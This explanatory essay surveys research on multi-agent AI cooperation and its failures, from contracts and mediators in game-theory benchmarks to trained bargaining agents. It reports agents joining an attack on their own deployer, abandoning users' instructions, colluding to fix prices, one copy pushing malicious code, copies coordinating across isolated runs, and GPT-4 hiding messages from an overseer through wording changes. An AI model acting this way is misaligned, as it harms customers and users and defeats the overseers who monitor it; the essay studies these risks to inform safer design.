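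Rules like these did not prevent every dispute, and agents sometimes overwrote each other's work. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began attaching digital signatures to their messages. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check these signatures. Unlike a friendly tone, a signature can show who sent a message, but it doesn't show that the message is true. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

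METR found that over 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack, partly out of a general tendency to help their peers. About 95% of the agents in the attack used the same unreleased model, and an OpenAI researcher said that some training had taught agents to collaborate. The agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Any of these factors could explain why they helped, even if the requests were not written persuasively.

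The investigators studied only agents that had used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the report doesn't compare those that used the board with similar agents that never found it or chose to ignore it, so it can't show how readily a typical agent would give up its own chances. AI agents also did most of the reading, and METR warns that their summaries may have been too charitable or made the group look better coordinated than it was.

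### Whose outcome counts

The agents at OpenAI helped one another and worked against the company that had set their tasks. The joint outcome for agents can therefore be very different from the outcome for their principals, even without an attack.

In the experiment with incompatible orders, at most one user could get the programming language they had asked for. A truce in which all three agents stop and ask a person leaves that choice with the users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead agreed to a contest to test the program's performance in each language and keep the winner. The agent that favoured Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. The other two accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions.

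Anthropic counts both kinds of agreement as truces. The contest may have produced a better program than an endless fight would have, but no user had agreed to let it settle the matter. The losing agents accepted the result graciously, but their users may have preferred them to hold out and ask before conceding.

An agent can also make concessions to someone outside the negotiation. After Ash published researchers' names without their consent, one researcher rejected each apology and remedy as inadequate. Ash eventually agreed to leave the chat server, its main way of communicating with its owner, and stayed only because the owner intervened. Shapira and colleagues argue that such agents lack a reliable model of whom they serve, and tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent, recent or forceful.

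Sometimes both agents and their principals gain while other people lose. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product at the same wholesale cost, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. In this kind of market, known as Bertrand competition, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers keep undercutting each other until the price is close to cost.

Suppose three sellers pay $10 per unit, and customers buy 90 units in each round. If all three charge $14, each sells 30 units and earns $120. A seller that charges slightly less takes all 90 sales and earns almost $360, but if the others respond by selling at cost from then on, it earns nothing in later rounds. Let δ again be the weight a seller gives to the next round's earnings. Keeping the price at $14 pays when 120/(1 − δ) is at least 360, or δ ≥ 2/3. With n sellers, the condition is

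δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With eight sellers, δ would have to be at least 7/8, because each seller has a smaller share to protect and more to gain from undercutting.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. In the example, the sellers together earn $360 more per round than they would at cost, all of it paid by their customers. This is a complete success only if the joint outcome excludes the customers, because the agents moved money from them to the sellers without creating any value.

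The agents didn't need a friendly or persuasive style to do any of this. When Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, they matched prices to the penny by watching each other's public listings.

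## What cooperative AI research adds: commitments, incentives and training

Anthropic's sellers could collude without exchanging messages, since they all earned more by matching prices than by undercutting one another. Researchers in cooperative AI study incentives like these and ways to change them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed the field as a research programme to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Much AI safety research is about whether one agent does what its principal wants. Two or more agents may each serve their principals faithfully and still leave everyone worse off, so researchers in cooperative AI study how those principals can get along.

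Dafoe and colleagues list four capabilities that agents need: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Suppose a self-driving car has to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver has to understand what the car is trying to do, and the car can help by communicating its plan. Even then, the driver may make room only if the car can commit to moving on instead of staying in the lane. Institutions, such as traffic rules and congestion charges, influence how all drivers behave.

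Dafoe and colleagues don't emphasise conversational style in their discussion of communication. They discuss how much a channel can carry and how fast, how agents teach each other, and whether agents have enough common ground to interpret a message. The Grok-3 agents that wrote their maze coordinates in different orders lacked this common ground, however polite they were. When agents' interests conflict, the main problem is deception, and cheap talk generally works better the more closely their interests match.

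### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents can fail. One is miscoordination, in which agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. In the paper's demonstration, two GPT-3.5 models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Without special training, they failed in 2 of 40 simulations. After one was trained on the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left, they failed in 31 of 40. Courtesy would not have helped, because each model was already trying to give way.

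Conflict occurs between agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues count a result as conflict if another outcome would have helped at least one agent and harmed none. Even a civil negotiation over the MIT chair would therefore count as conflict if it ended in impasse.

Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which began to use adaptive pricing software in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices high.

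Hammond and colleagues argue that better general abilities should reduce miscoordination but could make conflict and collusion worse. More capable agents are also better at pursuing goals that clash with the outcome people want.

### How a contract changes a prisoner's dilemma

One remedy for conflict is to change what agents gain by defecting. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this, including contracts. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. Defecting therefore earns an extra point whatever the other player does.

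Suppose both players accept a contract under which a player that defects alone must give the other 2 points. The lone defector then ends up with 3 − 2 = 1 point, and the cooperator with 0 + 2 = 2. The payoffs don't change if both cooperate or both defect.

| A player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 2 | 2 |
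| Defect, with contract | 1 | 1 |

With the contract, cooperating always earns 2 points and defecting always earns 1, so even a selfish player should cooperate. Both players should accept the contract, because without it they would probably both defect and earn 1 point each. The contract adds no points to the game, and if it works, neither player has to give up points.

Any payment t above 1 point, not just 2, makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other agent does. Cooperating is better against a cooperator when 2 > 3 − t and against a defector when t > 1, and both conditions reduce to t > 1.

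Enforcement also affects how large the payment must be. If a lone defector has to pay t points only with probability q, its average payment is qt, which must still exceed 1. A payment of 2 points therefore works only if more than half of defections are penalized, while a payment of 4 works if more than a quarter are.

Agents can still disagree about the contract's terms. If the contract also required one player to give the other half a point whenever both cooperated, they would get 1.5 and 2.5 points. Both would do better than without a contract, but one would gain more than the other. Conversational style could still affect which contract they agree on, even if it no longer affects whether they cooperate afterwards.

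### Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with three other mechanisms. One is a mediator, a program that plays on behalf of any agent that delegates its choice to it. Its rule, which players know in advance, can be to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. Two players that delegate earn 2 points each, and neither can exploit the other by refusing to delegate. The other two mechanisms are repetition, in which the same players meet many times, and reputation, in which players change partners every round but can see how a new partner behaved before.

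Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the study included three other games:

- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose prices from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns $2 more than the lower price and the other earns $2 less than it. Both could earn $5, but each gains by undercutting the other until both charge $2.
- In this version of the trust game, the investor chooses only whether to add $4 to an initial $1.
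- The public goods game has three players, and the shared pot grows by half.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. All except GPT-4o date from 2025. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own points. To choose a contract or mediator, each agent proposed one and the agents voted. They then played under the winning proposal.

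The researchers scaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates fully. They also simulated a population in which models that earned more gradually became more common. The last column shows the average score after 1,000 steps of this simulation, which they could not apply to reputation.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After better earners spread |
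|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | n/a |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | n/a |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games and lost points to the others. The instructions partly explain the defection, since an agent told to maximise its own points in a single round is right to defect.

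Contracts had the highest average, but their margin of error overlaps with the mediators'. Some of the gap is due to GPT-4o, which sometimes recognised that delegating to the mediator was its best choice but chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Even under contracts, Claude scored only 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, where a score above 1 means that an agent gained at others' expense.

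Reputation worked poorly because the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation, but universal defection is also stable under each of them, as it is in any repeated game.

The high scores in the last column depend on the assumption that users choose models only for their payoffs. The scores are still encouraging, because the same process almost eliminated cooperation when there was no mechanism.

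Contracts also need someone to observe what the agents do and enforce the payments. Contracts would do little to help the coding agents that broke promises because they had lost track of their own work. They can be too complicated for weaker models. In a stag hunt, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve the game for GPT-4o and Qwen.

### Training agents to bargain and cooperate

Developers can also change the agents instead of the game. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. What the model learns depends on whose gain the reward measures.

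*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer, rewarding it for its own economic gain. Against GPT-5.4, a seller it had not faced in training, the trained model reached a deal 75.0% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the untrained model. Its gain from bargaining rose about tenfold, from 0.039 to 0.408, so most of the improvement came from better terms rather than extra deals. GPT-5.4, as a buyer against the same seller, earned a reward of 0.18, less than half of the trained model's 0.41.

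The buyer's skill therefore carried over to an unfamiliar and more capable opponent. But in a price negotiation, only the extra deals could have increased the joint outcome. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) extends this kind of training from one buyer and one seller to several buyers at once.

Rewarding agents for their combined payoff avoids that problem but creates another. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating with a defector produces a total of 3 points (0 + 3), while defecting against it produces 2 (1 + 1). An agent that has learned to maximise the total should therefore keep cooperating with a partner that always defects.

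In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tried to train agents that cooperate but are harder to exploit. They used Advantage Alignment, which reinforces an agent's actions that help the other agent when the interaction has gone well for the agent itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, eight separate times and tested each version in 256 games per pairing.

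In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents earned nearly the full cooperative payoff with each other and with a partner that always cooperated, but they defected against one that always defected. In a bargaining game with messages, they cooperated with agents that had learned to maximise the combined payoff and avoided exploitation by agents trained with a more standard method. They could therefore cooperate with partners trained differently, but all of the trained agents came from the same small model, so the results don't show how they would treat a partner built on a larger model from another company.

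### Predicting teamwork from games

Developers could screen models cheaply if behaviour in simple games predicted how well a model works in a team. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested this in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, using 41 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each model played six games. Copies of it then formed four small teams, each with a shared budget for analysing data and writing a scientific report. A language model scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

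The table shows how the scores differed for models one standard deviation higher on three of the game measures, after accounting for general ability. In the weakest-link game, everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort any player makes. In the O-Ring game, agents withdraw tokens from a shared pool to improve their own work, and one poor contribution can ruin the group's output.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
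|---|---|---|---|
| More effort, weakest-link game | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| More given to the group, public goods game | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
| More tokens withdrawn, O-Ring game | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |

According to the paper's abstract, models that coordinated well in games wrote better reports on all three measures. The detailed results are less consistent. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote reports that were slightly more accurate but less complete and of lower quality. Models that were more generous in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

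Only withdrawals in the O-Ring game predicted worse results on every measure, and it is unclear whether they reflect greed. Under the game's formula, if all ten agents withdraw the same whole number of tokens, each must take at least 6 for the group to earn its reward. An agent that takes fewer may simply have misunderstood the game.

Kumar and colleagues present these links as predictive, not causal. Even the predictions are probably less certain than the published margins of error suggest. The analysis includes thousands of reports, but game behaviour varies only between the 41 models, and the equation has no separate term for each model to account for this.

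The study also tested a prompt that told agents to consider what the others were thinking. The prompt made them more cooperative in the games, but in the science teams it improved only completeness, by about 0.02. An instruction that improves cooperation in a game may therefore do little to improve practical work.

### Tone as a lever or a surface

Some researchers see an agent's manner as a practical way to improve its results. Vaccaro and Curhan, for example, want to find the best levels of warmth and dominance for negotiating agents. Tewolde and colleagues doubt that prompting agents to be prosocial is enough, because prompting works only if users or developers choose to do it, and they may gain by deploying selfish agents instead.

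Several results suggest that tone is a useful way to influence outcomes. Buyers prompted to be happy closed far more deals than neutral ones, and GPT-4o's research teams did much worse when prompted with harsh adjectives, although neither prompt changed the payoffs. A company that only wants its agent to close more deals may not care whether the words or the agent's own decisions made the difference.

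Other results suggest that incentives and procedures matter more than conversational style. Coding agents did equally well with or without messages, and a bonus for sharing information greatly raised o3's output, even though it was already instructed to cooperate. CoopEval's contracts worked without any attempt to make the agents friendlier.

However, none of these studies compared a friendly tone with an unfriendly one, so although they show that incentives can have large effects, they don't show that the effect of tone is small. Tewolde and colleagues also left cheap talk out of their comparison for theoretical reasons. Real models don't always follow the theory, so conversation might have raised the average score above 0.07.

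A direct test would have agents play the same prisoner's dilemma with or without a contract, while exchanging messages that differ only in warmth. If incentives override tone, warmth should make no difference once the contract is in force. Warmth might still help agents agree on a contract, though there was limited room for improvement in CoopEval, where at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time in most games.

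### When agents cooperate against other people

Agents that cooperate more easily can also collude more easily. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026), a description of a planned research project, warns that agents may serve their own users faithfully but make deals that hurt everyone else.

The contract that solved the prisoner's dilemma could also help sellers collude. In the earlier example of three sellers, undercutting the others raised a seller's earnings for one round from $120 to almost $360. A contract that made the undercutting seller pay the others $240 would remove the gain. The sellers could then keep prices high even if they met only once, and their customers would bear the cost. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this risk and advise caution in using their results.

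Recent incidents show that agents can also cooperate against the people who deploy them. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) discusses three cases, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the second, which occurred in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs that were meant to be separate. One copy also pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. In the third, from 2025, hackers split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to different Claude agents.

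Anderson concludes from the espionage case that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member seems safe. An agent that refuses an obviously harmful request may still complete one innocent-looking part of it. He also warns that copies of one model may go wrong together when they face the same situation, so a different model should monitor them.

His third lesson, that rogue groups will tend to develop more ambitious goals than individual agents, is more speculative. He says the OpenAI incident offers mixed evidence for it, since those agents never tried to do more than cheat on their test.

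Anderson's last lesson is that training against one failure can encourage another. OpenAI believes that its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work under a coordinating agent. Training agents to compete could make them harder to recruit into such a group, but also more hostile. After Anthropic trained Claude to do business tasks and resist adversarial agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated vending-machine market. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

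Punishing agents when a monitor catches them colluding may only teach them to hide it, and conversational style could help them do so. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models sent secret messages through small changes in wording. GPT-4 got its messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, although nobody had trained it to do this. One possible defence is to paraphrase every message, but Hammond and colleagues note that watermarks, a similar kind of hidden signal, can survive paraphrasing surprisingly well.
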